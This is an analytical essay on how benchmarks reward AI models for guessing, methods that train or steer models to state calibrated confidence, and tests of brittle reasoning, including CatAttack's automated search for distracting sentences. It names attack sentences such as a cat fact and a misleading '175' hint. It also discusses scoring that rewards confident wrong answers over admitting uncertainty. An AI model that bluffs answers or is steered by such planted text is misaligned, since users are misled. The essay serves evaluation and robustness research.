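If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its marking scheme can rank an answer with factual errors above one that admits uncertainty.

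Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got more right, 20.6%, but also got 76.8% wrong. When the prompt gave credit only for right answers and told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier score was lower because it was more willing to decline.

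It is harder to establish that such tests cause models to guess. Developers plausibly choose training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or how much it matters. A developer can also release a model that declines to answer most SimpleQA questions while accuracy is still the usual headline figure, as happened with GPT-5-mini.

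### The confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. They start from a confidence target *t*, the chance of being right above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

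$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The expected score is therefore positive when *p* is greater than *t*, and a model maximizes it by answering in exactly those cases.

| Target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 | Expected score at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
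| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

With a target of 0.5, an answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth giving. With a target of 0.75, the same answer loses 0.6 points on average, and the model should decline. (Giving *t* points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because it is easier to explain: if declining earns 75% credit, answer only when more than 75% sure.)

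GPT-5-mini scores well above o4-mini when each wrong answer loses a point. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini's original results give −4.8 points and o4-mini's give −56.2, both lower than the score for declining every question.

The rule depends on the model having a good estimate of *p*. In the earlier ten-answer example, a target of 0.75 allows only the five answers given at 90% confidence. Four of them are right in the original wording, for a score of 4 − 3 = 1, but only two are right after the rewording, for a score of 2 − 9 = −7. The penalty lowers the score when the model fails but gives it no way to predict the failure.

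To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues ran four models released in 2025 on SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard against false answers in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Under ordinary accuracy grading, this check lowered every model's score, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. When wrong answers lost a point and the prompt included the scoring rules, the check raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

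The check also improved scores when wrong answers lost a point but the prompt did not mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to favour the check. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the prompt explained the scoring. The paper also reports gains from the "mitigation" when the prompt states that there is no penalty, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

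When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt had told them the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that handles stated penalties well may not judge unstated ones correctly.

### AA-Omniscience

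One public leaderboard already uses a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of 6,000 factual questions, created by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty by testing them on models from many developers. The tested models have no search or other tools.

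If a model gets *c* questions right, *i* wrong and *p* partly right, and declines *a*, its score is

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 0. This matches the scoring of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence target of 50%, since their penalty for a wrong answer, *t*/(1 − *t*), equals 1 when *t* = 0.5. But the prompt is vaguer than they recommend, because it states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly without specifying how much better. A cautious model might therefore decline when it is 60% confident, even though answering would score higher on average.

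The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It is easily confused with the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which can be very different. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Leaving out partial answers, well over half of its answers were wrong. Grok 4 had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 64%, and about half of its answers were wrong. A user who saw only the answers would have found Grok 4 slightly more reliable, despite its much higher hallucination rate.

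When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

Most of this improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right at the settings that gave it a score of 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong. That is nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with about half for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had 36% accuracy. On this measure, the newer model is more likely to give a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. Its answers are still much more reliable overall, because it has the right one far more often. The index combines knowledge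 with willingness to decline, so a rise could come from either.

### Obscure facts and brittle reasoning

Declining to answer an obscure question mainly shows that a model can recognise missing knowledge. If it never learned the heating value of coal coke, many numbers will seem about equally plausible, so its repeated answers will tend to differ. Brittle reasoning can instead produce consistent errors. In the poppy-seed problem, a familiar pattern leads to one particular wrong answer, and a model may follow it every time. In Akimitsu's economics problems, an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12 points but barely changed the agreement between repeated answers. The two-answer check would probably have missed many of those errors.

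The theory is more relevant to brittle reasoning than the leaderboard is. Besides errors about arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues discuss errors that arise because a model represents a problem badly. Their example is letter counting, which is hard for models because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. Telling it to answer only if it knew did not prevent the error. This failure is closer to brittle reasoning than to a missing fact, since the word was in the question.

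A good score on AA-Omniscience is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when its reasoning fails. The penalty could help measure this if a test included several wordings of each question. The ten-answer model's results would then show its drop from 1 to −7, and its developer would have a reason to fix it.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Developers can also build the incentive into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and each update makes the ones with a high reward more likely. The usual reward for reasoning problems is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which has the same flaw as accuracy-only grading. A method called RLCR also has the model state a confidence *c* and subtracts the Brier penalty:

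$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the penalty is smallest at *c* = *q*, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), or *q*². The model gains by being honest about its chances and by improving them. The first term is essential. With the penalty alone, a model could earn the top reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

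Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward of 2*c* − *c*² for right answers and −*c*² for wrong ones. This is the RLCR formula, since 1 − (1 − *c*)² equals 2*c* − *c*². They used factual questions, many of which require combining two or more facts. Calibration error fell from 38.3% to 4.9% and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

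A model that stated about 36% confidence in every answer would also have a low calibration error, but its Brier score would be 0.358 × 0.642, or 0.230. The trained model's score of 0.166 is clearly better, so its confidence must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

Guo and colleagues also compared this training with methods that need less compute. Before training, the model gave more than 50% confidence to 88.5% of its wrong answers. Rescaling its confidence with a fitted formula more than halved the calibration error, but 53.4% of wrong answers were still above 50%. Teaching the model to copy suitable confidence scores from examples reduced that share to 7.3% but lowered accuracy somewhat. Reinforcement learning reduced it to 3.2% and raised accuracy slightly.

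In a separate experiment, they trained the model to insert a marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the model has probability *p* of being right, it averages 7*p* − 2 points without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. The scoring therefore sets a confidence target of about 57%, below which using the marker gives a higher average score.

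After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Average accuracy over six question sets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of the accuracy gain probably has little to do with uncertainty. The share of replies ending with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, and a reply without one is hard to mark as correct.

The signals can be useful to other software. With searches triggered by its stated confidence, the trained model answered 41.6% of questions correctly and looked up documents for 48.1% of them. A system that always searched answered 28.4% correctly. But Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, and they acknowledge that coding and longer tasks with tools may need a different approach.

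### What happens on unfamiliar tasks

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* provides a harder test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight other mathematics sets and eight sets from unfamiliar areas, mostly trivia and reading comprehension. They ran RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, which trains the model first for accuracy and then only for confidence. They also ran their own method, CalibSFT, which prepares a model before reinforcement learning.

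| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths (%) | Calibration error, maths (%) | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | Calibration error, unfamiliar (%) | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 34.4 | 0.72 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy reward only | 64.2 | 31.5 | 0.73 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 14.5 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6 | 16.9 | 0.81 | 43.7 | 24.0 | 0.70 |
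| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 14.2 | 0.80 | 46.4 | 25.5 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 0.71 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6 | 14.3 | 0.87 | 45.6 | 18.9 | 0.74 |

The second row provides some of the direct evidence missing from the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Rewarding only accuracy left the model badly overconfident on mathematics and made its calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks. But the model was already very overconfident before this training, so the reward did not create its overconfidence.

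On mathematics, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt cut calibration error by at least half without hurting accuracy. Errors also fell on unfamiliar tasks, but RLCR's was still 31.2%, more than twice its error on mathematics. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to about 0.70. A developer who measured calibration only on mathematics would have expected much better confidence scores than users would get on other questions.

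These results come from a team with its own method to promote, and the developers of RLCR and Rewarding Doubt might have chosen better settings. The unfamiliar tasks also differ in subject from the training problems, so they do not show how a model would handle a reworded problem of a kind it has practised, which might be easier or harder.

### Why the training falls short

The paper explains that reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence score only if the model happens to state one. Before training, fewer than 5% of the scores from three small reasoning models were below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly received one of a few high scores.

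The paper shows this with a formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards a given confidence value. If the model states value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, the push is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where *uᵢ* is the expected reward for stating that value and *J* is the average over all values. Suppose a problem has a 30% chance of a right answer, and the model states 95% in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 30% in the remaining one. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so the lower number is far better. But the push towards it is only about 0.001 × 0.42, or 0.0004.

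This helps explain why confidence varies so little with difficulty. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also reports that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with its test results, where RLCR raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82. Concentrated scores seem to slow improvement in AUROC but not prevent it.

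CalibSFT first trains the model on a wider range of confidence scores. The researchers sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target. It learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers, but learns confidence scores from both right and wrong ones.

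CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning lowered calibration error for all five reward methods tested, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but did not close the gap between the two. The lowest calibration error any combination achieved on unfamiliar tasks was 17.3%. On its own, CalibSFT nearly halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the confidence scores became more accurate on average but less useful for finding wrong answers.

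### Steering confidence without retraining

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) suggests that models already hold much of the information they need to state their confidence accurately, but fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each attempted every problem 50 times. Miao and Ungar then fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the share of successful attempts from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt did not mention confidence.

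Miao and Ungar compared a model's activations when it stated high and low confidence in the same question, and found a direction for stated confidence that was almost unrelated to the one for accuracy. Adding a multiple of this direction while the model writes raises or lowers the confidence it states. For each new question, they chose the multiple that should make the stated confidence match the probe's estimate.

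On MATH, a set of competition problems, this steering lowered calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. (The paper reports a four- to seven-fold improvement, but its figures give 3.4- to 10.6-fold.) Each confidence figure averages 50 replies, which the model gives without seeing an answer. The figure describes how likely the model is to solve the problem, so it cannot separate a right attempt from a wrong one at the same problem. Because the probe has to supply the estimate before the model can state it, a developer could show users the probe's number instead.

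Miao and Ungar also report that asking for a confidence score and a solution in one prompt makes the activation directions for confidence and accuracy oppose each other, which they call "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asks for the score first, and they read the activations before the model writes anything, including any reasoning. The prompt clearly has an effect, but the experiment does not show that reasoning causes it.

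Steering avoids the problem of rarely stated scores because it can push a model to a number it would almost never give on its own. It is unclear how well this would work on unfamiliar tasks. The confidence direction found on MATH carries over to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. At the strongest setting, it raised Llama's average confidence there from 18.7% to 76.2%, but Qwen's only from 64.0% to 68.8%. To improve calibration on MMLU, the probe's accuracy estimates would also have to carry over, and the paper reports calibration results only for MATH.

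## Irrelevant sentences added to mathematics problems

Miao and Ungar tested their steering method on competition problems in their original wording. An adversarial tester starts with a problem the model can solve and looks for extra text that makes the model fail. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, automated this search with a method called CatAttack. The best-known sentence it found is "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." According to the abstract, adding this sentence to any maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The detailed results in the paper's first version, from March 2025, do not support that claim, though two other sentences probably had a small effect.

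### How CatAttack finds its sentences

CatAttack uses GPT-4o as the attacker, giving it a maths problem, the correct answer and a record of earlier attempts. GPT-4o adds a few words before or after the problem, then criticises its addition and revises it if it has changed the problem's meaning. DeepSeek V3, a chat model that is cheaper to run than a reasoning model, tries to solve the modified problem. A judge model compares V3's answer with the correct one, and if V3 was right, the attacker tries again, up to 20 times. The judge only marks answers, so during the search only the attacker's self-criticism checks that the problem still means the same.

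Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. CatAttack led V3 to answer 574 of the other 1,618 incorrectly, or 35%. The researchers then gave those 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same company, and R1 got 114 of them wrong.

Finally, the researchers checked R1's failures by hand. Only about 60% of these altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. This leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems.

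Even the 35% success rate against V3 could be partly due to chance. Suppose the added text has no effect, and a model gets a problem wrong with probability *e* on each attempt. The probability of at least one wrong answer in *m* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - e)^m$$

A model that makes random errors on 2% of its attempts has a 33% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. V3's error rate on these problems is unknown, because the researchers kept every problem that V3 had solved once. But a search that stops at the first failure will collect many random errors along with those caused by the added sentences.

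The comparison with R1 has the same weakness. Every problem was on the list because V3 had just failed it, and V3 might also have solved many of them on a second attempt. The comparison therefore does not show that reasoning protected R1 from four out of five attacks.

### Three sentences, not equally irrelevant

From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that an attacker could add to any problem. They are the cat fact, a tip to save at least 20% of your earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

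The savings tip is plainly irrelevant to a geometry problem, but it can be relevant to a problem about money. In one problem, a woman spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes 10 months to recover the $25,000. Her profit must be $2,500 a month, so her revenue is $4,000. With the savings tip added, V3 answered $4,625. This would be correct if she saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to recover the $25,000. She would then need a monthly profit of $3,125, 80% of which is $2,500, and revenue of $4,625 to cover her expenses as well. A person might read the problem the same way.

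The question about 175 hints at a wrong answer. In the original problem, R1 correctly found that the side of a triangle was 61 units long. With the hint, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem suggested it. This failure resembles deferring to a mistaken user more than being distracted by trivia.

### What "300%" means

The researchers added each sentence to 225 new problems and tested R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, running each version of each problem six times. The paper reports the factor by which each sentence raised the error rate, so the table's error rates for single sentences are those factors multiplied by the base rate. The table matches results to sentences on the assumption that the paper lists both in the same order.

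| Added text | R1: ratio | R1: error rate (%) | Distilled model: ratio | Distilled model: error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Savings tip | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.94 | 5.5 |
| Cat fact | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| Hint of 175 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.83 | 8.0 |

The cat fact did not affect R1 and only slightly affected the distilled model. No single sentence more than doubled either model's error rate.

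The abstract's other main claim is that wrong answers become more than 300% more likely. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeats the mistake in a heading about "300 percent more errors" above the same two figures. The absolute increase is 3 percentage points, or 30 more wrong answers per 1,000 problems.

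A ratio can make a small effect look large when the base rate is low, so without that rate it is a poor measure of harm to users. In the *Brittlebench* experiments, runs of extra spaces raised Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks from 21.4% to 27.9%. That is an increase of only 30%, but it adds 65 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, over twice as many as R1's tripled error rate added. Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a July 2025 summary of CatAttack, reports that some models became up to 700% more likely to err on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.8%, or from 10% to 80%.

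### The sentence or the extra attempts?

The bottom row of the table counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail, compared with one for the base rate. If R1 had a 1.5% chance of failing each time, independently of the added text, it would fail at least once in three attempts on 4.4% of problems, compared with the reported 4.5%. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives 8.3%, above the reported 8.0%.

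This calculation gives an upper limit on how much chance contributes. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, and if R1 always failed on the same ones, three attempts would still give 1.5%. The true contribution of chance is between 1.5% and the upper limit. A fair control would run the original problem three times and count how often at least one answer is wrong. Tests that rewrite medical questions or paraphrase instructions to AI agents need the same control.

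The single-sentence rows are better evidence because they do not combine several chances to fail. The savings tip raised the error rate in both models, and the hint doubled it in R1. But the differences are small. At an error rate of 1.5%, a model gets three or four of the 225 problems wrong in each pass, and at 3.0% it gets about seven wrong. Repeating each problem six times reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but a few unusual problems could still account for most of the difference.

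### Longer answers

The added sentences also made answers longer. This table gives the share of answers that exceeded each multiple of the original length. It includes two OpenAI models for which the first version of the paper reports no error rates.

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long (%) | Over twice as long (%) | Over four times as long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
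| R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

In the triangle problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens for its original answer and 16,420 after the hint. Longer answers cost more and take more time even when they are right, so a developer might notice this effect before any loss of accuracy. But the length of a model's answers also varies when the same problem is repeated, and these percentages do not subtract that variation, so some of the long answers would probably have appeared without the added sentences.

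### Searching for failures and applying fixed changes

CatAttack revises its text until the model fails. Other tests apply the same list of changes to every question, whether or not they cause errors. CatAttack's method is better for finding out what a determined attacker could do, while a fixed list gives the average effect of each kind of change.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) is an early example of the fixed approach. It turned GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers could change while the method of solution stayed the same. It also added statements that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. The models it tested are now old, but later tests have kept the basic design.

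Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, used both approaches on small models. Their search used a model's internals to find a five-token prefix that pushed it towards a wrong answer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.7% to 25.3% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 77.3% to 61.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It fell from 56.0% to 3.9% for CODI, a latent reasoning model that does its intermediate steps in vectors of numbers instead of text.

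For their fixed test, Chen and colleagues put irrelevant passages containing numbers in front of each problem. A problem counts as solved only if the model gets it right with every passage, so random errors accumulate here too. But the latent models' accuracy fell faster with these passages than with prefixes of random tokens. This suggests that the passages' content caused some of the drop, which cannot be inferred from CatAttack's combined figure.

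The fixed changes that Romanou and colleagues applied in *Brittlebench* include typos and extra spaces. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos. The extra-space test adds one to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Few people type like this, so the drops of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 probably overstate the effect of ordinary typing mistakes.

Paraphrases are closer to the way wording normally varies between users. In the worst case, they lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points on average, but lowered the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by 5.7. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions tidier and easier than a person would.

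Some changes had large effects for no obvious reason. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered the accuracy of Qwen-8b, a small open model, by 16.5 points, but that of Opus 4.5 by only 1.9. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so small differences on a leaderboard may depend on formatting.

### Errors in a partial solution

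In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) changed the reasoning rather than the questions. They gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked the models to complete it. They tested five kinds of change, using 100 problems for each.

| Change to the partial solution | Average drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
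|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 18.0 | 58 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Different units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A negative number means accuracy rose. With 100 problems, each point is one problem, so differences of one or two points mean little.

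Wrong arithmetic did the most damage, mainly to small models. In one problem, the partial solution contained 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the partial solution contained 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, corrected it and got the right answer. Catching such mistakes matters when one model continues another's work.

The tiny drop from irrelevant steps in *Fragile Thoughts* is compatible with Akimitsu's result, in which an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12 points. Akimitsu's problems were much harder, and his models had to solve them without any steps provided, whereas the model in *Fragile Thoughts* receives correct steps along with the irrelevant ones. The extra text can even reveal the answer. In one example, the question asks for Rachel's age, and the irrelevant remarks mention that she is 19.

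### When step-by-step reasoning helps

Asking a model to reason step by step has done little to reduce brittleness. Romanou and colleagues tried it with Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, extra spaces or missing short words. The model became more accurate overall, but the accuracy it lost to these changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Training a model to reason may help more. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting information to maths problems in Bengali. With step-by-step prompting, ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points. Models trained to reason lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens. One ordinary model, Llama 3 8B, lost only 3.2 points on one set of problems, but it had solved only 26.4% of them before the change. A model that already fails most problems has little accuracy to lose, so drops, like ratios, are hard to interpret without the starting accuracy.

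Akimitsu found no such benefit in economics, where models lost about as much accuracy whether or not they reasoned by default. The reasoning models' answers became slightly less consistent, so checking whether repeated samples agree might catch more of their errors. Asking the models to rate difficulty would not have helped, because if anything they rated the problems with the irrelevant passage as slightly easier.

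The kind of distraction probably explains some of these differences. The most harmful additions in *DAGGER* were quantities belonging to people or things related to the subject of the problem, which produced error rates of 46% to 94%. The cat fact has no number and no connection to the problem, and it had almost no effect on R1. Real requests are more likely to contain related quantities, such as last year's prices in an email that also gives this year's, and a model that ignores cat trivia could still use the wrong price.

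Weights & Biases reports that telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors from CatAttack but did not eliminate them. Further training made some models more robust, but new irrelevant sentences still caused failures. A developer who trains a model on known distractions therefore cannot use the same distractions to show that the problem is solved.

### Failures that the test creates

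A perturbation test can also record a failure when the model's reasoning is sound, if the alteration changes the problem's meaning. People had to discard about 40% of R1's apparent failures in CatAttack for this reason.

Romanou and colleagues found another example in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Damaging the words in the prompts lowered Qwen-32b's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their code, which failed to run. Romanou and colleagues conclude that this copying, not a failure of reasoning, caused the drop.

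The paper's GSM8K results are also hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70b solved only 53.8% of the original problems, and its score rose by 11.8 points after additions to the prompt such as a persona or an emotional phrase. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved around 90% of GSM8K problems, though it started from correct partial solutions. The larger model's low score may be partly due to how the software extracted its answers.

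Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many questions in the *Fragile Thoughts* test with different units do not specify a unit for the answer. A question about how long a journey takes can be answered correctly in seconds or minutes, but the answer key contains only one number. Some of GPT-5.2's 8-point drop may therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed to zero as puzzles grew beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

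Critics, including Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models could not have passed some of these tests. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. At about ten tokens a move, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens, but 13 need about 82,000, more than an output limit of 64,000 allows. The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The test counted a failure even if a model's answer was that the puzzle was impossible.

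Both objections are sound, but they do not explain all the failures. Apple's researchers also reported failures on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so neither objection applies to it. The results for small puzzles may still show a real weakness, but those for the largest puzzles are not evidence about reasoning. A tester can tell these cases apart by checking whether each puzzle has a solution and whether a complete answer fits within the output limit.

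### The newest models

The newest models named in these results are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Akimitsu's test is more recent, from July 2026. None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September 2026.

Higher benchmark scores do not show whether models are less brittle, and brittleness is harder to detect on easy problems. If a model gets 1.5% of problems wrong and an added sentence doubles that rate, a test needs about 1,500 different problems in each version, run once, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. CatAttack's main test had 225. A much smaller test could detect a large drop in accuracy if it used harder problems, on which the model already makes more mistakes.

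## Medical questions where the familiar answer is wrong

The leading models now score almost the same on ordinary medical exam questions. MedQA, a standard test, consists of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. In April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led the *MedQA* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a model evaluation company, with 96.5%, a fraction ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases.

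Models could earn these scores partly by recognising familiar patterns. Several groups of researchers have tested this with questions in which the familiar answer is wrong, so a model that gives it fails. The cat fact and the poppy seeds, by contrast, leave the correct answer unchanged.

### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each (for example, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step.

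| Model | Right before (of 68) | Right after (of 68) | Drop (points) | Drop given in the paper's text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The paper identifies the models by number, but its results table and text are inconsistent for three of them. The table lists the models by size of drop, so they may have been renumbered there. If so, the last column is correct.

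Each question is worth about 1.5 points, so the smallest drop, R1's net loss of six questions, is uncertain. Bedi and colleagues report that it was statistically significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. In the exact form of the test, six losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.03, but seven losses and one gain give 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The confidence intervals are also odd, because every bound is a whole number of 74ths (2/74 and 14/74 for R1) although there were 68 questions. These problems don't undermine the larger drops, which are far too big to be due to chance.

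### Reasoning or exam habit?

Bedi and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that both versions of a question need the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. In the original, a model can succeed by picking the best option, even if it isn't sure that option is right. In the new version, it has to reject every remaining option, which means judging whether each one is good enough. Suppose the right answer is reassurance and another option is a harmless blood test. A model that slightly prefers reassurance gets the original right, but it may choose the blood test once reassurance is gone.

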